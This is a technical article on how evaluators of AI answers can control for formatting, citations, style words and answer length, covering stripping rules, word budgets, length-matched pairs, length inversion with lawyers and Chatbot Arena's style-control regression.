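1. It removes stock openings. If a text begins with a phrase such as "Sure," "Of course," or "Here is a rewritten version", the program deletes everything up to the first colon at the end of a line. If the first 200 characters contain no such colon, it deletes up to the first line break, provided that the break also falls within those 200 characters. Otherwise it leaves the opening alone.
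2. It removes stock closings, such as a word count in parentheses, and rows of hyphens at either end.
3. It deletes HTML tags, the symbols that mark mathematical notation, and the asterisks around bold or italic phrases of up to six words.
4. It unifies characters. Curved quotation marks become straight, long dashes become two hyphens, and short dashes and minus signs become one hyphen. Superscript and subscript digits become ordinary digits.
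5. It replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with a single space.

The program removes openings before it merges lines because it uses line breaks to find where an opening ends. If it merged the lines first, it would leave most of these openings in place.

Nakajima and Mizuno also kept the raw outputs, so anyone can trace an error to the rule that caused it. The steps for openings and closings changed only 349 of 91,953 AI texts, and 222 of those came from one model, Llama 3.1. The later steps changed 46% of the AI texts and 17% of the human ones, even though the same rules applied to every text.

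Nakajima and Mizuno had told the models to write a single paragraph without headings or bullet points, so their program doesn't handle them or tables. An evaluator of chatbot answers would need to add rules for all three and display every answer in the same typeface, size and column width, since a narrow column makes an answer look longer.

### When formatting carries meaning

Some of these rules would introduce errors into an evaluation of correctness. Step 4, for example, turns 10<sup>16</sup> (ten quadrillion) into 1016. This hardly affects a detector of typical AI phrasing, but a rater would blame the answer for the mistake.

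The rule for openings can also delete useful content from ordinary answers. If a reply about cleaning products begins with the line "Of course, never mix bleach with ammonia." and no line in the first 200 characters ends in a colon, the program deletes this warning as a pleasantry. The rule was safer for abstracts, which rarely begin with phrases like "Of course".

Merging lines can destroy computer code. In the programming language Python, indentation determines which commands the computer repeats:

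```python
for price in prices:
    total += price
print(total)
```

This program adds up the prices and prints the total once. If the last line were indented like the one above it, the program would print a running total after every price. Step 5 turns both versions into the same line of text, so a rater couldn't tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

Removing the formatting from a table can also remove information. For example, a table of medicine doses links each dose to an age group and a time of day. Without the rows and columns, the reader has to guess who should take which dose and when.

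If a user asks for a table and only one of two systems provides it, that system has followed the instruction better, but stripping the table hides this from raters.

How much can be removed safely depends on the task:

| Type of answer | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Short factual answer, essay or letter | Remove markup and unify characters, but keep paragraphs |
| Step-by-step instructions | Keep the numbered steps and remove bold type and emojis |
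| Computer code | Keep line breaks and indentation, and show all code in one font |
| Mathematics | Keep exponents and fractions, and display all formulas the same way |
| Data or comparisons | Put every table in one plain design |
| Answer in a format the user requested | Keep the format |

Stripping formatting can also make text harder to read without changing its meaning. *MDEval* (2025) argues that headings, bold type and lists help people read long answers, and the learning experiments described earlier support this for teaching material. Stripping may also affect some systems more than others. If a system organises its answers under headings, removing the heading marks leaves short fragments between sentences, while a system that writes in paragraphs loses nothing. An evaluation that favoured the first system could then favour the second.

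To test whether removing formatting helps more than it harms, researchers could show people pairs of answers in which one answer has a known error. In one version of each pair, only the wrong answer would have formatting. In a second version, both answers would have it, and in a third, neither would. Each rater should see only one version of a pair.

Suppose raters pick the correct answer in 55 of 100 pairs when only the wrong answer has formatting, in 80 when both have it, and in 74 when neither does. Formatting only the wrong answer therefore causes 25 extra errors, and stripping the formatting from both removes 19 of them, or (74 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 76%. The other six remain because plain text is harder to read. A researcher who used the plain pairs as the no-cue baseline would always get 100%, because that baseline and the new design would be the same.

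### Clues that remain in the wording

Formatting can reveal which system wrote an answer, and a rater who recognises a system may vote on its reputation. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the words of each answer with "xxx" and kept only the markup. Each model still had a distinctive pattern. Claude often used no bold type or headings, while ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each numbered item in bold. Stripping the markup removes these patterns.

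Hiding formatting leaves other clues to AI authorship in place. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports interviews with five people who had compared scientific texts by human writers with a language model's paraphrases. They said the features that made them suspect AI included punctuation and bullet lists, but also repetitive vocabulary, sentences of similar length, and the number of references and abbreviations. Most had guessed which text came from the model, though they were not very certain.

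Software can do much better on stripped text. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each model version and set it to wrongly flag about 1% of human abstracts. Half of the 23 detectors caught at least 99.9% of their own version's rewrites. But a detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, which suggests that the two versions leave quite different traces. People are unlikely to notice as much as a program trained on thousands of examples, but the wording contains enough information to identify a source, so evaluators still need to test whether people can guess the source of stripped text.

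### Removing citations

Citations can impress raters whether or not they support a claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from systems that search the web. For around 800 conversations, they had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a statistical model of the votes, where a coefficient of zero means no association, supporting citations were associated with more votes (0.285), and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.273).

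Miroyan and colleagues describe these results as correlational, and answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of citations in a randomised experiment. The 303 participants typed their own questions and rated how far they trusted ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The researchers added the citations after ChatGPT wrote the answer, so they could not have made its text more accurate. Some participants got links from a web search on the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

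People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although they trusted random links less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants rarely checked the citations, hovering over one to see its web address for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%).

In the comparison of zero, one and five citations, the researchers counted about 3,040 ratings as separate observations, but each person gave ten, so one trusting person could raise ten ratings. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the same number of independent ratings would provide. The experiment also measured trust without checking whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how many errors the citations caused.

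In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) removed all citations and references from their system's answers before raters saw them, to make a comparison fairer. The system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Raters compared its answers with the highest-voted answers from a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit answers seldom include citations, so raters could have used citations to identify the AI.

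They also hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions, because their usual detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want. These raters preferred the system's answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. A separate comparison used answers by people who had the same browsing tool, and both sets of answers kept their references. In that comparison, raters preferred the system's answers 56% of the time. The 13-point difference doesn't measure the effect of removing citations, because the opposing answers, the raters and the instructions also changed.

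Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with references more meaningful. Without references, raters struggled to check facts even with a search engine, because they often needed expert knowledge. Removing the references didn't fully hide the source either, since the system's style still differed from Reddit's. Some Reddit answers also contained links that raters were told not to follow, and the researchers suspected this could have counted against those answers.

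An evaluator can avoid part of this trade-off by having one group check whether the references support the claims and another compare the answers with the references hidden. This takes more work, but the evaluation still uses the information in the citations, and the second group can't be swayed by how many there are. The split makes little sense for a literature search, where finding good sources is the main task.

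### Masking style words

Rules can also hide individual words. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, used this method to judge programs that change the style of a text, in this case by turning negative Yelp reviews into positive ones and vice versa. Raters had to decide how well the rest of the content had been preserved, which is difficult when they are supposed to ignore some of the changes and disagree about which ones.

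The researchers first trained a simple statistical classifier to predict whether a review was positive or negative based on its words. They then made a list of style words from those that most influenced the prediction, such as "horrible" and "refreshing". A program replaced every listed word with the same placeholder in both the original and the new version, and raters scored the similarity of the two texts from 1 to 5.

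One original text called the staff "incompetent", and the new version called them "amazing". Masking replaced both words with a placeholder, so raters could focus on whether the two texts still described the same people.

Three raters judged 244 texts from each of three programs. Mir and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the proportion of rater pairs that gave the same score, and $\bar P_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Masking raised kappa for all three programs, from an average of 0.173 to 0.297. If chance alone produced 25% agreement, for example, actual agreement would rise from 38% to 47%.

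Raters still disagreed often, and better agreement doesn't show that their scores were more accurate, since identical placeholders may simply have made the texts look more alike. Mir and colleagues had no independent measure of how much content had survived, so they couldn't tell how much of the rating error the placeholders removed.

They also recognised that the list could include content words by mistake. The word "dog" is neutral in "a man with a dog" but an insult in "that man is a dog". They kept the list short to reduce this risk, although a short list leaves more style words visible.

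The method needs more care when raters judge AI answers. Mir and colleagues treated praise and criticism as style, but in most evaluations a claim about whether the staff are competent would be part of an answer's substance. One of their examples also marks the "n't" in "wouldn't recommend" as a style word. If a program masked the same letters in "don't take this medicine with alcohol", the rater could no longer see whether the advice was safe. Words such as "may" and "probably" affect an answer's tone, but they also show how certain a claim is.

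Masking may be more useful for checking a rewrite than for comparing two systems. A checker looking for content drift has to ignore intended changes of style, and masking a short list of harmless words, such as "furthermore" and "delightful", could make that easier. The list should exclude negations, numbers and expressions of certainty, because changing any of them can alter a claim.

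## Matching and reversing length

Deleting markup and masking words barely change an answer's length, and no rule can shorten an answer much without deleting content. To keep length from deciding a comparison, evaluators can instead give every system the same word budget, keep only pairs of answers that are about equally long, or have a system regenerate its answer at a chosen length. They can also use regeneration to reverse which answer is longer and estimate how much of a preference is associated with length.

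### How strongly people prefer longer answers

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language about health, finance and local culture. Three workers judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers on a smartphone, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The longer answer won more than half the time. Its advantage grew as the difference in word count increased, then shrank once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that the very long answers often contained gibberish, because language models still wrote these languages poorly.

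Watts and colleagues describe the preference for longer answers as slight. GPT-4, used as an automatic judge, chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two differed by 40 to 100 words, and the human workers favored longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. Some of this may be good judgment, because Watts and colleagues noticed in individual votes that people liked answers that explained things with examples, which make answers longer.

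A small test in *WangchanLion and WangchanX MRC Eval* (2024), a paper on a Thai language model, gave a stronger result. Ten people compared long and short answers to 50 questions. The long answer won 31 times and the short one 12 times, with 7 ties, a win rate of 69% for the long answers if a tie counts as half a win. However, the short answers came from an existing dataset and a language model wrote the long ones, so the pairs differed in more than length.

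Medical studies often have the same problem. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those of volunteer physicians to about 200 questions on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Medical evaluators preferred the chatbot almost 80% of the time, according to a summary by NEJM. But the physicians' answers averaged 52 words, less than a third of the length of the chatbot's. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, people rated an AI answer to a health question above a human one for empathy and clarity. The AI answer was also much longer and more clearly structured, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the preference came from those differences.

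Patients may also need the extra words. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4, somewhat too short, while the language model's averaged 3.4, somewhat too long but slightly closer to the ideal. The patients also rated the model's answers as more complete, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for the physicians'. Cutting the model's answers to the physicians' length would probably have removed some of what these patients valued.

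Experts don't always prefer longer answers. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of advice after spinal surgery, experts rated longer chatbot answers slightly lower for quality (rank correlation −0.24) and completeness (−0.22). Length had no visible relation to their accuracy ratings (0.02). ChatGPT wrote the shortest answers, averaging 294 words against 445 for Gemini and 462 for Claude, so the correlation may partly reflect how the experts felt about ChatGPT. Even the shortest answer had 227 words, and readers may gain nothing from more text beyond a certain length.

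### Word budgets

The simplest control is to tell every system how much to write:

1. The evaluator chooses a budget, either one number for the whole test or a separate number for each question.
2. Every system receives the same extra sentence in its instructions, such as "Answer in about 150 words."
3. A program counts the words in each answer and flags any answer that misses the budget by more than a set tolerance, for example 10%.
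4. The system answers the flagged questions again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The evaluator records any question on which it still fails.
5. The evaluator compares lengths pair by pair before raters see the answers.

The last step matters because two systems can have the same average length even when their paired answers differ greatly in length. If one system writes 50 words and then 250, and the other writes 250 and then 50, both average 150 words, but the answers in each pair differ by 200 words.

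Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, ran the same survey with and without a length limit on GPT-4's answers. They compared GPT-4 with columnists because the physicians in earlier studies had been brief and had often not tried to show empathy, whereas columnists usually do. They took 50 social dilemmas from ten newspaper advice columns, such as *Dear Abby* and *Miss Manners*, had GPT-4 answer them, and removed phrases that revealed the author, such as "I am a chatbot". Each participant read one dilemma with both answers and said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall.

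The first survey had 404 participants and set no length limit for GPT-4. Its answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142. Participants favoured GPT-4 on all five questions. For the second survey, with 401 new participants, the researchers asked GPT-4 to answer each dilemma in fewer words than the columnist had used. Its answers then averaged 143 words, one more than the columnists', and participants still favoured it on every question. The test statistics imply that about 73% of them called its answer better and about 69% called it more empathetic.

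Length alone therefore can't explain the preference. About 77% of participants in the second survey called GPT-4's answer more complete, although it was no longer than the columnist's on average. GPT-4 may have covered more points in the same space, or arranged them so that they looked more thorough. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody counted the points and a social dilemma has no reference answer to check them against. Only 49% of participants correctly identified the computer's answer, so recognising GPT-4 doesn't explain their preference either.

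In this survey, the columnists had written at a length that suited them or their newspaper, while GPT-4 had to match that length. This makes GPT-4's win stronger evidence against a pure length effect, but it also means participants were not judging the answer GPT-4 would normally give.

AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots deemed 'empathetic' to cancer patients* describes a test in which three chatbots answered 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs. The chatbots were told to keep every answer within 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Oncology specialists still rated the chatbots' answers higher for quality. A single limit allows a 30-word physician reply to be compared with a 125-word chatbot answer, so it controls length less tightly than a separate limit for each question.

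Answers are sometimes about equally long even without a length limit. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, experts judged the accuracy of answers to 13 questions without knowing whether the US National Cancer Institute or ChatGPT had written them. The two sources used similar numbers of words. The institute's answers scored 100% for accuracy and ChatGPT's 96.9%, so ChatGPT's usual advantage with raters didn't appear. The task was also different, because the experts gave a yes or no on accuracy instead of picking a favourite. With scores so close to the maximum, a surface cue had little room to show an effect.

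A length budget can reverse the conclusion about whether a system has improved. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Zephyr-7B to reply with more empathy, using conversations between people as examples. The people in those conversations wrote briefly, and the model learned to do the same. Its average reply fell from 152 characters to 63. Raters with a background in psychology or social work then scored replies for empathy and clearly preferred those the model gave before this training.

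To check whether length was responsible, the researchers also had the untrained model write shorter replies. They suggested brevity in its instructions and capped reply length in the software, which brought the average down to 75 characters. Compared with this version, the trained model scored as high or higher on most empathy questions. Without this comparison, an evaluator would have concluded that the training had failed.

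The control also made the untrained model repeat itself more often. Across 2,540 test conversations, the number of different replies fell from 2,529 to 2,326. An automatic measure of how specific the replies were also fell, so some of the untrained model's original lead may have come from specificity that it lost under the budget. Sotolar and colleagues advise against dismissing people's preference for longer replies and suggest training on longer examples.

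A length limit set in the software stops the model after a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text), even mid-sentence, and raters may then mark the answer down for a missing conclusion. Requesting a length in the prompt is safer, although some systems follow such instructions less accurately than others. If the evaluator drops every answer that misses the requested length, the remaining questions may be the ones that were easy for the less accurate system.

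A test with a word budget measures how well systems write at that length. A system that selects the most important fact has an advantage at 50 words, while a system with more to say has an advantage at 500. An evaluator who doesn't know what length users want can run the test at two or three budgets and check whether the same system wins each time.

### Selecting length-matched pairs

An evaluator who already has a large collection of votes can keep only the length-matched pairs. No system has to write new answers, and raters judge the answers that users received.

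The evaluator counts the words in both answers, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and keeps the pair if

$$\frac{|w_A - w_B|}{\max(w_A, w_B)} \le t$$

where $t$ is the tolerance. With $t = 0.10$, a pair of 150 and 165 words stays in, because the gap is 9.1% of the longer answer. A pair of 150 and 170 words drops out at 11.8%. The evaluator then calculates win rates or a Bradley–Terry ranking from the remaining votes.

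Comparing only answers of similar length can distort the sample badly. If one system is usually wordy and the other terse, their answers match in length only when the wordy system's answer is unusually short or the terse system's is unusually long. Such answers may be better or worse than the systems' typical ones.

Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions. The wordy one writes about 300 words on 800 of them and about 150 on the other 200, where it doesn't know much about the subject. The terse one usually writes 75 words, but it writes 150 on the 200 questions it works through carefully. If these two sets of 200 questions are independent, both systems write about 150 words on 20% × 20% = 4% of the questions, or about 40.

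| | Wordy system | Terse system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at its usual length | 640 of 800 (80%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| Correct at about 150 words | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Correct on all questions | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
| Correct in the 40 length-matched pairs | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The wordy system is more accurate overall, but the terse one is far ahead in the length-matched pairs. Length matching causes this reversal by comparing the wordy system's weakest answers with the terse system's best, so even unbiased raters who recognised every correct answer would rank the terse system first.

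The selection also discards 960 of the 1,000 questions, so the evaluator would need 10,000 questions to obtain 400 matched pairs. In practice, even fewer pairs match when the two systems' lengths rise and fall together, as they usually do because a complicated question draws a longer answer from both. Many of the matched pairs may come from requests that specify a length, such as a 150-word biography, which are not typical of what people ask.

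Widening the tolerance keeps more pairs but brings back the length difference between the systems. At $t = 0.50$, a 150-word answer counts as matched with a 300-word answer, and the wordy system will almost always have written the longer one. The evaluator can check for this by counting how often each system wrote the longer answer in the remaining pairs. They should also report the share of pairs kept and compare the remaining questions with the full set by subject and difficulty. If there is an answer key, comparing each system's accuracy on the two sets would reveal the reversal in the table.

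### Regenerating an answer to a target length

Regeneration keeps the questions that selection would discard. The evaluator leaves one answer alone and has the other system write a new answer of the required length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a study of legal documents written by a language model, describe a procedure that works for any target:

1. Count the words in the answer that stays and calculate the target length $T$. For a length-matched pair, $T$ is simply that count.
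2. Give the model its original instructions and settings again, with an added request for about $T$ words and a reminder not to mention the requirement.
3. Accept the first complete answer whose length is within 5% of $T$.
4. If an answer misses, multiply the number of words requested by $T$ divided by the number of words received, and try again. The multiplier can't go below 0.8 or above 1.25.

Suppose the target is 1,800 words and the model returns 1,500. The multiplier is 1,800 / 1,500 = 1.2, so the next request is for 2,160 words. If the model again writes less than requested and returns 1,780, the evaluator accepts the answer because it is between the limits of 1,710 and 1,890. If the first attempt had produced only 1,000 words, the multiplier would have been 1.8. The upper limit on the multiplier reduces it to 1.25, giving a request for 2,250 words, so that one odd answer can't lead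 to an absurd request.

Regenerating an answer at a different length can also change its content, because the model starts again from the question. A longer version may include an exception missing from the original or a new error, so an evaluator with an answer key should grade each new answer afresh. In style normalization, by contrast, the rewriter has instructions to preserve every claim.

Which answer the evaluator replaces also matters. A model may pad its answer with repetition when it has to expand it, or drop the explanation when it has to shorten it. If the evaluator always expands the terse system's answers, only that system risks padding. Expanding the shorter answer in half of the pairs and cutting the longer one in the other half would spread the risks across both systems.

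### Length inversion with practising lawyers

In a length inversion, the evaluator makes the shorter answer in a pair the longer one, and raters judge the pair again. Yang and colleagues did this with lawyers, starting with 30 tasks from a private collection of legal work by Harvey, a company that builds AI for law firms. Sixteen concerned business transactions, such as revising a clause in a client's favour, and fourteen concerned litigation, such as preparing questions for a first client interview.

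Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 documents for each task at each of three quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance all to the document's level. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating the quality differences and considered this one realistic. The researchers also checked the levels with an automatic judge, GPT-5.4, which preferred excellent documents to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good documents to intermediate ones in 67 of 100.

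The "better" document in this study is the one written to more demanding instructions. Nobody independently confirmed that each excellent document was better than its rivals. The researchers chose this approach because legal writing has no simple answer key, and a well-written brief can still lose in court if the facts are bad.

Fifty-one practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience scored documents against lists of criteria in about half of their tasks and compared pairs of documents in the rest. In 1,530 comparisons, they picked the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

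In 99.3% of these comparisons, the better document was also the longer one. A typical excellent document was 1.38 times as long as a good one and about twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers can't have relied on length alone, because they would then have scored 99.3%, but they may still have relied on it heavily. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, long enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, while in half of the pairs the two documents differed by about 600 words or more. Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons for a task, so the lawyers had already done some of the reading for later comparisons, but Yang and colleagues also suggest that they may have saved time by favouring longer documents.

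To separate length from the rest, the researchers kept each excellent document and had the model write a new, longer document at the lower level. If the excellent document had $w_E$ words and the lower-level one had $w_B$, the target was

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

This reverses the gap in length but keeps its size in words, because $T - w_E = w_E - w_B$. If the excellent document has 1,400 words and the good one has 1,000, the target is 1,800, so the good document goes from 400 words shorter than the excellent one to 400 words longer. The reversed gap is somewhat smaller in proportion. The excellent document was 40% longer than the good one, which is now 29% longer than the excellent one.

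Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs, each corresponding to a pair they had judged before. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now chose the document with the less demanding instructions more than half the time.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent won before | Excellent won after | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
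| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

### Separating length from the rest of the preference

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide the original preference into two parts. $L$ is the advantage that an excellent document gets from being longer, and $Q$ is the advantage it gets from everything else. Without either, it would win half the time. Before the inversion both parts help it, and afterwards length counts against it:

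$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L$$

$$p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $Q$, and adding them removes $L$:

$$L = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{2} = \frac{0.703 - 0.437}{2} = 0.133$$

$$Q = \frac{p_{\text{before}} + p_{\text{after}}}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} - 0.5 = 0.070$$

The excellent documents originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance. About 66% of that margin (13.3 points) is associated with length, and the other 34% (7.0 points) with other differences between the documents.

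After the inversion, the win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length had no influence, it would have stayed at 70.3%, and if length were the only influence, it would have fallen to 29.7%. The observed drop was about two thirds of that full drop.

The estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for $L$ runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2. The share tied to length could be from about 44% to 94%. These intervals account for differences between the twelve lawyers but not for any similarity between judgments on the same task, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

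The researchers don't attribute the whole 66% to bias. Two of the six qualities they asked for were completeness and analytical depth, and a lawyer who covers more exceptions will usually write more. A senior colleague who prefers the longer memo because it deals with those exceptions is judging substance. The model includes that legitimate preference in $L$, along with any preference for length itself.

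The new documents may also have improved. The model assumes that $Q$ stays the same, but an intermediate document that grows well beyond its original length has room for analysis that it previously lacked. Suppose this extra analysis raised the lower-level documents' chances by $d$. The second equation then becomes

$$p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L - d$$

and the calculation above overstates $L$ by $d/2$ and understates $Q$ by the same amount. If $d$ were 10 percentage points, the true length component would be 8.3 points instead of 13.3, and its share of the original advantage would fall from 66% to 41%. If the model had instead filled the extra space with repetition and made the documents worse, $d$ would be negative and the true share would be higher than 66%. An expert check of how much useful analysis each new document had gained would help to settle this.

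Repetition could have had some effect. The lawyers had already seen the excellent document and might have chosen it less often the second time anyway. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because all 300 repeated judgments involved a new document and nobody judged an unchanged pair twice. A fall of 26.7 points seems too large for repetition to be the main explanation, but having a group judge the old pairs again would have tested this directly.

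### Why a small length gap isn't enough

The original 1,530 comparisons seem at first to contradict the inversion. Yang and colleagues sorted them into four equal groups by the difference in word count:

| Gap in words | Better document won |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, and the researchers found no clear trend. In the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps, the better document's win rate was only 2.9 points below the overall rate of 66.9%. An evaluator who saw only this table might conclude that length hardly mattered.

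But the longer document was still the better one in almost every pair, including those with small gaps. If the lawyers noticed which document was longer more than by how much, narrowing the gap would have little effect compared with reversing it. Yang and colleagues consider their results compatible with this explanation. It also fits the Indian-language votes, in which the preference for longer answers stopped growing at gaps of around 100 words. Most of the lawyers' pairs had much larger gaps.

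An evaluator who selects length-matched pairs may therefore gain almost nothing from a loose tolerance. Making each system the longer one equally often could matter more than reducing the average gap. Selecting pairs couldn't have achieved this balance for the legal documents, because the better document was longer in all but about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons.

An evaluator can produce this balance with length inversion. One group of raters sees the original pairs, another sees the inverted pairs, and the evaluator averages the two win rates. For the lawyers the average is 57.0%, which is also the model's estimate for documents of equal length. Using separate groups would avoid the problem of repeated judgments.

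Whether balancing length makes judgments more accurate depends on how length relates to quality. In the original pairs, length helped the lawyers identify the better document. The model suggests that it raised their success rate from 57.0% to 70.3%, so the share of error removed by balancing length is not meaningful for those pairs. In the inverted pairs, length was misleading and lowered their success rate by an estimated 13.3 points. Balancing length would recover those points in an evaluation where wordy answers tend to be worse, but lose a similar number where they tend to be better.

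Balancing also makes a preference harder to detect. An evaluator needs about 45 independent votes for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 70.3% from 50%, and about 400 if the true rate is 57.0%.

### Length and automatic judges

Automatic judges also tend to reward longer answers, at least in studies that examined length without reversing it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank medical answers and used a regression to control for the question, the judge, the system that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher for single questions and 3.00 places higher in six-turn conversations. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes much of the effect to longer answers containing more information, but notes that more information doesn't always make an answer better. As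 with the lawyers, it's unclear whether the judges prefer longer answers because they are better.

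## Correcting for style after the votes are cast

Length inversion requires new answers and new votes, which a public arena can't easily get because visitors ask their own questions, vote and leave. The arena can instead correct its ranking with style control. It leaves every answer and vote unchanged, estimates how strongly features such as length and bold type are associated with winning, and calculates how the systems would rank if their answers had equal amounts of each.

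### The regression behind style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran Chatbot Arena. It keeps the difference in strength from the Bradley–Terry model, $\xi_A - \xi_B$, and adds one term for each style feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

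Each $z$ measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each $\gamma$ is a coefficient that shows how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The four features are the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program counts the four features in both answers of every vote.
2. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two counts by their sum, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$.
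3. It rescales these ratios so that the coefficients of different features are comparable.
4. A logistic regression finds the strengths and coefficients under which the recorded votes are most probable. The ranking uses only the strengths.

Step 2 divides each gap by the two answers' total. A 20-token gap becomes 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

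The regression can separate a system's strength from its wordiness because each system's answers vary in length. If systems win more often than usual when their answers are longer than usual, the length coefficient rises. Each style feature has one coefficient, which all systems share.

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with the three formatting features alone, and with length alone:

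| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the model, one unit of extra length is worth about 43 Elo points, and one unit of extra lists is worth about 5. The coefficient for lists more than triples without length in the model, so most of the apparent advantage of lists comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

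Suppose system A beats system B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and A writes 400 tokens each time while B writes 200. Without a length term, A's lead is ln(60/40) = 0.405, or 70 Elo points.

To include length, the analyst first calculates the ratio, (400 − 200) / (400 + 200) = 0.333. If the rescaling divides by a standard deviation of 0.333, then $z = 1$. With the length-only coefficient of 0.267, the model becomes

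$$0.405 = (\xi_A - \xi_B) + 0.267 \times 1$$

After the correction, A leads by 0.138, or 24 Elo points, so the model predicts A would win about 53 of 100 comparisons at equal length. If A had won only 55 of the original 100, the correction would have put B ahead by about 12 Elo points.

### Which systems moved in 2024

The correction changed the ranking of August 2024 considerably. Systems can share a rank, which is why four of these five started in sixth place:

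| System | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting moved some systems further in the rankings than the small formatting coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the model controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone. The eight-place rise overstates the effect of formatting, because the formatting terms also pick up part of the length effect when length is left out of the model.

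On a subset of hard prompts, correcting for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st, GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th, and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th. LMSYS had first asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' anecdotes suggested otherwise. The corrected order was closer to those anecdotes, but anecdotes are weak evidence that it was more accurate.

### Emojis, tone and Arena's current practice

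In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort each chatbot's tone into one of five categories from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone was associated with winning (0.029), and neutral and negative tones with losing (−0.026 and −0.043). Emojis had almost no association (−0.004), consistent with the earlier finding that people don't share GPT-4's preference for them. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

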